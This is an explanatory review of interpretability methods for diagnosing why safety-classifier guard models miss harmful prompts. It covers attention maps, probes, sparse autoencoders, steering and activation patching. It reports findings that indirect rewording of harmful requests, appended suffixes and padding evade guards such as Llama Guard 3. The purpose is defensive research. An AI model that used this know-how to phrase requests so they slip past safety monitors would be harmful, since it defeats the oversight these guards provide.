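*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer averages these hidden states, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

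They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the output changes after deleting the word. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A range means the average differed between the two labels.

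| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

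A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank two words in the same order just over two thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. The last column comes from simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement was much higher in these models, which suggests that the BiLSTM lowers agreement by mixing information from other words into each hidden state.

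Low agreement between attention and another measure doesn't prove that attention is the one at fault. Chaszczewicz cites later work arguing that agreement is a poor test because it assumes the other measure is nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace also caution against treating gradients as the ground truth. However, on almost every task, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

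Their other experiments changed the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Weights that instead highlighted "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and new weights was close to its maximum, which is 0.69 with natural logarithms.

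Suppose, for example, that the output layer would give three hidden states scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 if it received each one alone. Any attention weights then produce an average score between 1.9 and 2.1, and a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. The weights hardly affect the prediction because each hidden state already contains the information needed to make it.

The diabetes task was an exception, because changing the attention weights did change the output when the network predicted diabetes. A few telltale words probably determine that prediction. When the network predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same result.

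### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights, which no trained network had produced. Jain and Wallace had attached them to a finished network, separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

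They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-label tasks, again with BiLSTMs. One test replaced the learned attention with equal weights. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on both news-sorting tasks, so they dropped those tasks. If a network does just as well without learned attention, its attention weights are unlikely to explain much.

In another test, a small MLP that sees each word without its context used the BiLSTM's attention weights. If the weights are higher on informative words, they should help the MLP too. The table shows F1 scores.

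| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | MLP, equal weights | MLP, its own learned weights | MLP, BiLSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The MLP did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with its own on all four tasks, so the weights are not arbitrary. But this test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, and a word can be informative without being the one the BiLSTM relied on.

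The strictest test trained a whole new network to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words:

```
loss = TVD(new predictions, old predictions) − λ · KL(new attention, old attention)
```

With two labels, TVD is the difference in the predicted probability. KL measures how much the two sets of attention weights differ, and a larger λ rewards a larger difference.

On film reviews, one such network had a divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, close to the maximum, and an F1 score of 0.905. A network trained only to imitate the predictions scored 0.906. On the diabetes task, a similar divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.779 to 0.690, which is below the score with equal attention weights. Jain and Wallace's conclusion therefore holds under the stricter test on film reviews but not on diabetes.

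The MLP scored only 0.700 on film reviews when it used the new network's attention weights. Those weights favoured words that reveal little on their own. The new network could still use them, presumably because its hidden states spread the review's sentiment across many positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the original network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without any adversary. For hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the weights varied widely from run to run. This could make a guard's misses harder to diagnose, because a missed prompt is labeled "safe", which, like "no diabetes", means the network detected nothing. Attention maps for such labels may vary for reasons unrelated to the error. Comparing several training runs of the same guard would show how much they vary from run to run.

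### Removing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard, asking only whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the final attention layer, regardless of which words those states came from. They set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Without the rescaling, the layer's output would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

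The networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating. In one design, a recurrent network attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence that received the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label.

They then removed items one at a time until the label changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by the gradient with respect to each weight. In every network that mixed context into its hidden states, the gradient order changed the label sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports the idea that context mixing is a large part of the problem.

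Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) report a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured how much information each hidden state contains about the network's output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, the states with the most attention also tended to be the most informative. The link was less reliable with dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers. However, their dot-product version used a fixed learned vector in place of a query, so it isn't a close model of a transformer head.

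The type of task may also matter. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights were more informative when a network compared two texts. A guard such as Llama Guard does something similar when it compares a policy with a conversation. But when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Jain and Wallace found correlations of only 0.36 to 0.42 between attention weights and gradients, about the same as for sentiment classification.

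### Why transformers are harder to read

These recurrent networks had one attention layer, which fed the output directly. A transformer guard has dozens of layers with many heads each, which complicates using its attention maps as explanations.

**Mixed hidden states.** From the second layer on, attention connects hidden states that already combine several words, so a large weight on the position of "poison" is also a weight on the other words mixed into that position. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that in BERT, a word contributes a smaller share of the hidden state at its own position in later layers, though it usually remains the largest single contributor. The position is therefore a reasonable guide to the word, but a weaker one in later layers.

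**Different weights with the same effect.** Brunner and colleagues also proved that if a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. Here is a case with three tokens and values of one entry each:

```
values:                      1,   2,   3
weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4  →     0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2
weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1  →     0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2
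```

A head in Llama 2 7B has value vectors of 128 entries. For an input of 400 tokens, the last token's attention weights could change in at least 400 − 128 − 1 = 271 independent directions without affecting that head's output.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof largely ignores a limit imposed by the size of the key vectors. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it can't produce every possible pattern. This limit leaves fewer alternative patterns, but a visible change in a map still may not affect the output.

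The suggested remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the separator token. This peak disappeared in effective attention, which fits the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for that token.

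**Many heads at once.** A fall in one head may not matter if another head still carries the same information to the readout position.

**Paths that bypass attention.** Attention maps leave out the residual path, which carries each hidden state forward unchanged, and the MLPs' additions to it. Suppose the heads add 3 to the verdict margin for both the original and altered prompts, while the MLPs add 1 for the original and −4 for the altered one. Ignoring the final normalisation step, the margin falls from 4 to −1 and the verdict flips, even though the attention maps could be identical for both prompts.

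*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) directly tested whether more attention changes what a language model does. The experiment added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. The largest bonus raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. It had no measurable benefit in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B, mixed effects in OPT-1.3B and a possibly harmful effect in Llama 3.2 3B.

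Inserting commas between clauses did improve the models' predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their evidence is limited because they ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds and confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they looked for benefits at 40 to 90. They also changed every head equally, which could hide an effect confined to a few. Blocking experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues also show that attention matters in some places.

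### Deletion tests on a guard

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* names two common tests of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only those words are kept. If a classifier gives a prompt a margin of 4, and the margin falls to 1 without the highlighted words but is still 3.5 with only those words, the map has highlighted words that matter to the classifier's score.

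This test works for a correct "unsafe" verdict, but it can be misleading for a flip. Suppose an alteration adds a sentence and the heat map highlights it. Removing the sentence will always restore the correct verdict, because that leaves the original prompt, which the guard judged correctly. Any map that highlights the whole addition would therefore pass. A more informative test would remove one word of the addition at a time and check whether the words with the most attention have the largest effect on the margin.

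Deletion can also fail the validity condition. A prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the guard's training data, so the guard may react to the gaps. Replacing the words with neutral ones of the same token length reduces this risk.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The guard missed the prompt because its attention left the harmful word" sounds like one claim, but it combines four:

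| Claim | Evidence needed | Can heat maps supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attention weight on the harmful word fell | Aligned weights from the original and altered runs, in named heads | Yes, for a single prompt |
| It fell more than neutral text would explain | A third run with a control insertion | Yes, for a single prompt, with a third map |
| It fell more in flips than in altered prompts the guard still caught | The same measurements on many prompts of both kinds | No, this needs statistics across prompts |
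| Restoring the weight restores the verdict | An intervention on the guard's attention | No |

The prompts from the earlier worked example can illustrate the third claim. Suppose the share of attention on the harmful words fell as follows (invented figures):

| Prompts | Average fall with neutral text | Average fall with the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 52 missed only after the alteration | 0.05 | 0.14 |
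| 116 caught both times | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The alteration drew much more attention away from the harmful words than neutral text did, so the second claim holds. But attention to those words fell almost as much in the prompts that the guard caught as in those it missed, so the third claim fails.

Even if attention fell much more in the flips, that would be only a correlation. To test whether the drop causes the error, researchers could restore the weight on the harmful words in the altered run to its original value and see whether the margin recovers. As a control, they could add the same amount of weight to a harmless word. They could also lower the weight on the harmful words in the original run to see whether that alone produces the error.

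A successful restoration isn't enough without the other three claims because, as with the Gamma-Guard repair, extra attention might correct a verdict even if attention had never fallen.

Lv and colleagues' heat maps support at most the first claim for Llama Guard. Hu and colleagues' measurements support the second claim, but only in chat models. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test the fourth claim, because they blocked attention to the suffix and did not restore the original attention weight on the request.

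### What heat maps are good for

Heat maps are still useful, and they take little extra computation because a guard computes its attention weights on every run anyway. Leave-one-out needs 400 extra runs for a prompt of 400 tokens, and testing each head of Llama 2 7B separately needs 1,024. If the maps narrow the search to 20 heads, they remove 98% of the head tests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly describes methods that highlight important inputs as useful for triage, debugging and initial audits, but insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation. Experiments by Serrano and Smith and by Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights do contain some information about importance. The main risk in using the weights to choose candidate heads is missing a head whose weights stay the same while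 the content it passes on changes.

Attention maps can also refute an explanation. Suppose researchers believe that a long suffix fools a guard by diluting attention to the harmful words in ten heads. If those heads' attention weights on the harmful words are the same with and without the suffix, dilution there can't be the cause, and researchers can rule it out without an intervention.

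## Comparing hidden states and features layer by layer

The hidden state at the readout position combines what every attention head and MLP has added, so it can reveal changes that attention maps miss. Researchers can also compare it between a prompt and its paraphrase, even if no words line up.

Hidden states are difficult to compare directly because of their size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama guard has a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer, and almost any edit changes nearly all of them. Researchers reduce each vector to a few numbers, usually in one of four ways. All four need control insertions, because adding neutral text also changes the hidden states.

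### Principal-component plots

A plot made with principal component analysis uses the directions of greatest variation as its axes. A text's position on the first axis is

```
u₁ = the vector u of length 1 for which u · h varies most across the texts
coordinate = u₁ · (h − average h)
```

The main problem is that the largest variation in the hidden states may not matter to the verdict. Suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 5 along a direction that tracks the prompt's length, and 1 along the direction that determines the verdict. The first axis would mostly show length. If an alteration adds a sentence, the altered prompts would form a separate cluster whether or not the guard misjudged them, and a change along the verdict's direction might not be visible. The plots that Lv and colleagues drew for Llama Guard's layers may have the same problem.

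Plots of hidden states can separate texts by something other than harm. Fomin plotted hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together, and the texts formed distinct clusters by source dataset. A plot is more useful if it marks flipped pairs, unflipped pairs and controls in different colours. If the controls move as far as the flipped prompts do, the distance doesn't explain the errors.

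### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Lv and colleagues also used, applies the guard's final output step at every layer to get a verdict margin:

```
m(layer) = (o_unsafe − o_safe) · norm( h(layer) )
```

Here o_unsafe and o_safe are the output vectors for the two words, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. At the last layer, the result equals the guard's real margin. In the layers just before it, the lens can show roughly where the margins of two prompts separate.

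The lens is unreliable in early layers. For example, layer 10 might store evidence of harm in the first entry of the vector, and later layers might move it to the second entry, where the output step reads it. The lens would then give a margin of 0 at layer 10 for both harmful and harmless prompts, even though a classifier trained on that layer could tell them apart.

A flat early curve can also be accurate. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at each layer of several chat models, which avoided applying the final output step to earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, readings for harmful prompts still stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more by the last layer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The logit lens alone can't show whether an early layer has no evidence of harm or has it in a form that the output step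 can't decode.

### Difference-of-means directions and probes

A harm direction is simple to calculate. Researchers run a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless texts through the guard, average the hidden states of each set, and subtract:

```
v = average h of harmful texts − average h of harmless texts
reading(x) = v · h(x) / ‖v‖
```

Researchers often rescale hidden-state readings so that ordinary harmless prompts average 0 with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. A reading of +3 is then 3 SD above the average harmless prompt. If an original prompt reads +3 and its altered version reads +1, the safety classifier's hidden state has moved towards those of harmless texts.

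A probe learns the direction from labelled examples instead. The usual kind, logistic regression, gives a probability:

```
p(harmful) = sigmoid( w · h + b )
```

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) lies between the two methods. It starts with the difference of means but gives less weight to directions in which texts with the same label vary a lot. If the class means differ by 2 in each of two uncorrelated features, and the features have within-class variances of 4 and 1, the LDA weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2/1 = 2.

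Mohammad and Bayazıt compared several kinds of direction in a detector that classifies prompts by how their readings change across the layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 86.3 with LDA, 85.8 with the difference of means, and 77.2 with random directions, so a high score alone does not show that a direction represents harm. Using only the last layer's reading gave 84.7, so including the earlier layers added 1.6 points.

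They also added harmless text to the end of jailbreak prompts. Adding 10 tokens lowered the detector's F1 from 86.3 to 85.8, and adding 200 lowered it to 81.5. Harmless padding can therefore weaken a harm reading, so researchers should subtract its effect before attributing a drop in the reading to an alteration's wording.

The main weakness of these methods is that the direction reflects everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the harmful examples are blunt commands and the harmless ones are polite questions, the "harm" direction will partly measure bluntness. Fomin measured a similar overlap in a probe of Llama 3.1 8B. The 16 directions that best identified the source dataset accounted for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

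Removing those 16 directions lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.75 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of injection attacks, llmail, but fell by 34.4 points on another, InjecAgent. The directions probably carried information about both the dataset and the attack.

A probe can also find information that the guard doesn't use. If a probe on layer 20 predicts "harmful" while the guard outputs "safe", the information was available at layer 20, but later layers may not have used it.

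### When hidden states move after training

A probe can become unreliable if its weights stay fixed while the model underneath changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper. They trained logistic regression classifiers to detect toxic comments from the last-token vectors of two Qwen models, using a balanced set of 10,000 online comments. They then perturbed the test vectors and left the classifiers unchanged.

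A disturbance of about 0.02 reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored confidence alone might not notice the failure. Researchers who reuse a probe after the guard is trained further should therefore retest it on labelled texts.

The disturbance was larger than the turn of about 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 entries has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

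One result is also hard to explain. In some tests, the disturbance moved every vector by the same amount in the same direction. Apart from a small effect of rescaling the vectors, this adds the same constant to every score of a linear classifier, so the ranking of the comments and the AUC should hardly change. Yet the paper reports an AUC near chance in these tests. Something else may have changed between training and testing, and checking the code could settle this.

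Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drift may not resemble real model updates, and they did not test a real update or a guard model. They also report that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, but the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so size could be the cause.

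### Sparse autoencoder features

A direction has to be chosen in advance, usually by collecting examples of harm. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from a model's hidden states, without labels. It converts each hidden state into feature activations and then tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

```
z = ReLU( W_enc · h + b_enc )        feature activations
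ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec                rebuilt hidden state
```

Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing its input accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. The autoencoder Fomin used for layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active for an average token. People or another language model then name a feature from the texts that activate it most.

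Fomin trained a logistic-regression probe on these features to detect malicious prompts. A feature's contribution to the score is its weight in the probe times its activation. In a published example, a role-play prompt with a dangerous chemistry question activated feature 9788, which responds to requests to ignore safety rules:

```
contribution = weight × activation = 3.88 × 0.64 ≈ 2.5
```

The useful figure for a pair of prompts is the change in the feature's contribution. If an alteration lowered this feature's activation from 0.64 to 0.10, its contribution would fall from about 2.5 to 0.4, lowering the probe's score by 2.1.

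The example also shows why a list of top features can mislead. The probe gave the prompt a probability of 0.896, which corresponds to a score of about 2.15 before the sigmoid. The ten largest contributions add up to 59.7, so the remaining features and the constant must have contributed about −57.5. Even the smallest of the ten, 2.27, is larger than the final score. Setting any one of them to zero would therefore have pushed the probability below 0.5, so the list is not enough to identify one feature as the reason.

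Some of the feature names look doubtful too. The third-largest contribution, 10.8, came from a feature named for non-English text and encodings, although the prompt was in plain English. Another of the ten features was named for inappropriate content involving minors, which the prompt did not mention.

Some features only mark where a text came from. To find them, Fomin retrained the probe 18 times, leaving out one dataset each time, and calculated how much of each feature's weight remained in the worst case:

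```
retention(j) = lowest value of ( weight of j without one dataset / weight of j with all datasets )
```

In Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) kept less than half their weight when one dataset was missing. In Gemma 3 27B, 22 of 50 did (44%). The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and Llama's share ranged from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 unstable features barely distinguished malicious prompts from benign ones, and may have responded to something like the layout of an email collection. The other six were active much more often on malicious prompts, so a researcher who checked only which prompts activated them would probably have trusted them. But their weights depended on particular datasets, and one kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

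Removing all 14 unstable features barely changed the average AUC on unfamiliar datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the unstable features caused the probe's poor performance on new data. The features' contributions describe the probe's score, not what Llama itself computed. Diagnosing a guard would require an autoencoder trained on that guard's hidden states, since fine-tuning may have changed them.

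The vector rebuilt from the features never exactly matches the hidden state, so the features can miss the part that changed the verdict. On unfamiliar datasets, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.838 with features and 0.912 with the original hidden states, although in Gemma the feature-based probe was more accurate. Features may also be unstable on altered prompts, which are the inputs being diagnosed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the input were enough to manipulate the features.

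### What these readings add to an attention map

A harm reading has a sign, so it can show whether a hidden state moved towards harmful or harmless texts. An attention weight can't show this. Together, the two measurements help narrow down where the error arose, provided the changes are larger than in the control run:

| Attention to the harmful words | Harm reading at the readout position | Where to look next |
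|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The heads whose attention moved |
| Unchanged | Falls | The hidden states of the harmful words, or the MLPs |
| Falls | Unchanged | Later layers, since the evidence of harm still arrived |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but the verdict flips | Later layers, or information that the harm direction misses |

In the second case, researchers can also take a reading at the harmful words. If the reading has already fallen there, the attention heads are copying weaker evidence. If it hasn't, the evidence is lost on the way to the readout position or at that position. These patterns suggest where to intervene with patching or masking, but they don't prove a cause.

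### How softer wording lowers a guard's harm reading

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied this kind of reading to guards given the same request in different wordings. The study took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write two more versions of each, so that every request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version.

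Two language models, including the main rewriting model, checked that the versions had the same intent but clearly differed in explicitness. Two people then checked 100 of the sets. They judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of sets, respectively, and ranked the indirect version least explicit in 88% and 83%. They reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked some direct versions above the blunt ones. The contrast between indirect and blunt is therefore more reliable than the steps between them.

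Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The last column covers 344 requests that Gemma 4 31B, a chat model from Google, refused when they were worded bluntly but answered at least once in eight attempts when they were worded more softly.

| Guard | Indirect versions flagged | Direct | Blunt | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
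| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

The figures imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged the blunt version but missed the indirect version of at least 79% of the requests. A looser threshold helped only a little. When allowed to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, the guard still missed 272 of the 344 requests.

The guards were also weakest on the requests that Gemma would answer. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those Gemma refused and 4% of those Gemma answered. Qwen3Guard caught 55% and 26%, respectively.

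To see what happened inside the guards, Karne built a difference-of-means harm direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and took readings along it at the last token before the verdict. In Qwen3Guard, the harm reading for the 344 requests was 2.1 SD lower in the version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version. Llama Guard 3's readings also fell with softer wording. Gemma's own harm reading fell by 3.8 SD on the same requests, which may be why Gemma and the guards tended to miss the same ones.

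The direction explains Llama Guard 3's verdicts better than Qwen3Guard's. In Llama Guard 3, the reading along the direction caught 3% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, using a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. This is close to the guard's own 4%. In Qwen3Guard, the reading caught 13%, half of the guard's own 26%, so Qwen3Guard must also use information outside the direction.

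The versions differ in length and framing as well as bluntness. The median length is 46 tokens for indirect requests, 20 for direct and 32 for blunt, and an indirect version could use a hypothetical or fictional setting. Length alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the guards flagged the blunt versions most often even though the direct ones were shorter. But there was no control that added a neutral setting of the same length, so the effect of softer words can't be separated from the effect of the framing.

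### Steering the guard without changing the text

A fall in the harm reading could accompany the missed requests without causing them. Karne therefore changed Qwen3Guard's hidden states directly, a method known as steering. The explicitness direction e is the average difference between the blunt and indirect versions, scaled to length 1:

```
e ∝ average of [ h(blunt) − h(indirect) ]
steered h = h + α · s · e
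```

Here s is the average distance between the two versions' hidden states, and α sets the strength. Karne calculated e from half the requests and tested it on indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered. The intervention changed the hidden state of every prompt token at eight layers (13 to 19 and 22) without changing the text.

The three comparison directions were e with its harm component removed, a direction derived from blunt and indirect versions of 450 harmless prompts, and a random direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the guard flagged.

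| Strength α | Explicitness | Explicitness without harm | Explicitness from harmless text | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

At half strength, the explicitness direction raised the flag rate from 26% to 91%, while the random direction raised it only to 28%. With its harm component removed, the explicitness direction still raised the rate to 57%, about half of the original increase, and moved the harm reading by no more than 0.2 SD. The guard therefore seems to respond to explicitness partly through information that the harm direction does not measure.

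The direction derived from harmless text made the guard flag 96% of the indirect harmful requests at full strength, even though that text contained no harmful requests. At half strength, it raised the harm reading by 2.5 SD, about as much as the original explicitness direction did (2.4 SD). This suggests that the "harm" direction partly measures bluntness, which is an example of the weakness of difference-of-means directions described above.

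Steering at half strength raised the reading by 2.4 SD, more than the 2.1 SD difference that real rewording made on the 344 requests. Steering puts the whole distance into one shared direction, whereas real rewording moves each request partly in its own direction. The additions at eight layers can also accumulate. The result at α = 0.2, where the reading rose by 1.2 SD and the flag rate reached 57%, is therefore more reliable evidence about changes of ordinary size.

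The random direction is a weak control, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with anything the guard uses. A direction for another change in style, such as formality, would be a harder test. Karne also reports steering only on harmful requests. If the same push made the guard flag most harmless prompts as well, that would be evidence that it biases the guard towards "unsafe" in general, rather than helping it detect harm it had missed.

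Karne says the steering result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Information about harm may remain elsewhere in the hidden state after one direction is removed. The test covered one guard and one way of finding directions, and it did not try single layers. All requests were single messages in English.

### Training the guard on several wordings

If explicitness is a shortcut, training that breaks its link with the label should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with LoRA on 450 of the requests and held back the other 197. The first column of results shows how many indirect requests the guard caught out of 105 held-back ones that Gemma had answered. The other columns show false positives on harmless prompts with indirect wording, false positives on the safe prompts in XSTest, and average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

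| Training examples | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |
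| The same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

The second and third versions of the training data also included ordinary harmless prompts. When only harmful prompts were worded indirectly, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of danger and flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings reduced this rate to 1.1%. The penalty in the last row discouraged the guard from changing its original scores on harmless prompts.

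Karne applied a common remedy for false alarms by adding 1,350 safe prompts that sound harmful, taken from the benchmark OR-Bench, to the harmful requests in their original wording. Detection got worse, and the guard caught only 3.5% of the indirect requests. Many OR-Bench prompts are indirect, so the guard probably learned to classify indirect wording as safe. Adding the same prompts to the fourth training set cancelled its gain on the other benchmarks, where recall fell back to 44.1%.

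Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, but with a larger increase in false positives. Training on both kinds of prompts in three wordings raised the share of indirect requests it caught from 4.8% to 90.5%, but also raised its false positive rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 29.6%. With the alarming-word prompts and the penalty, the false positive rate fell to 13.3%.

Karne then repeated the harm readings inside the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard. In the original guard, harm readings were 0.72 SD higher for indirect requests that Gemma refused than for those it answered. After training on harmful and harmless prompts in three wordings, the gap was 0.12 SD, and both the reading and the verdict flagged 95% of the answered requests. In the version trained with the penalty, the verdict again flagged 95%, but the reading flagged only 69%. These readings come from one training run and include some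 of the training requests, but they suggest that the measured direction did not capture everything the guard had learned.

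## Testing causes by changing the model's internals

To test whether a change in attention or in a harm reading causes a flip, researchers change an internal value while the guard runs and see whether the verdict changes. Karne steered Qwen3Guard this way, pushing its hidden states along a chosen direction. Activation patching instead replaces the value with one the guard computed for another text.

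### Activation patching

Suppose a guard catches a harmful prompt and misses its altered version. Patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the original prompt, save the output of every attention head and MLP at every position, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the altered prompt and record its margin.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the changed value.
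4. Record the new margin, then repeat step 3 with the next component.

Researchers usually report the recovered fraction, which is the part of the lost margin that the patch restores:

```
recovered fraction = (patched margin − altered margin) / (original margin − altered margin)
```

In a hypothetical example, the margin is +3 for the original prompt and −1 for the altered one, and a patch raises the altered prompt's margin to +1. The recovered fraction is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, and the verdict returns to "unsafe" because +1 is above zero. If the margins had been +1 and −3, recovering the same fraction would have raised the altered prompt's margin only to −1, and the verdict would still be wrong.

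The fraction is unreliable when the two margins are close. If they are +0.2 and −0.2, an accidental change of 0.2 looks like a recovery of half the difference, so the margins belong in the report too.

Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the altered run into the original, and the two tests may give different results. Suppose either of two heads can carry enough evidence for an "unsafe" verdict, and altering the prompt disables both. Restoring one head in the altered run brings the verdict back, so that head is enough to repair the error. Disabling the same head in the original run leaves the verdict unchanged because the other head still works, so the failure of one head is not enough to cause the error.

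A patch may also work only because it pushes the guard towards "unsafe". Researchers can check this by copying the same component's output from an unrelated harmful prompt. If that restores the verdict just as well, the component carries a general signal of harm rather than information about this request.

### Making the positions line up

If an alteration adds 20 tokens, the original has nothing to copy into those positions. The simplest remedy is to pad the original with 20 neutral tokens in the same place, so that the control insertion becomes the source of the patch. The added text then has the same length in both runs but different content. If padding lowers the original's margin from 3 to 2.2, the right starting point for the formula is 2.2.

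The padding token that BERT-type models use to fill up short inputs is a poor choice because the software normally gives it no attention weight. It would align the positions but not reproduce the dilution.

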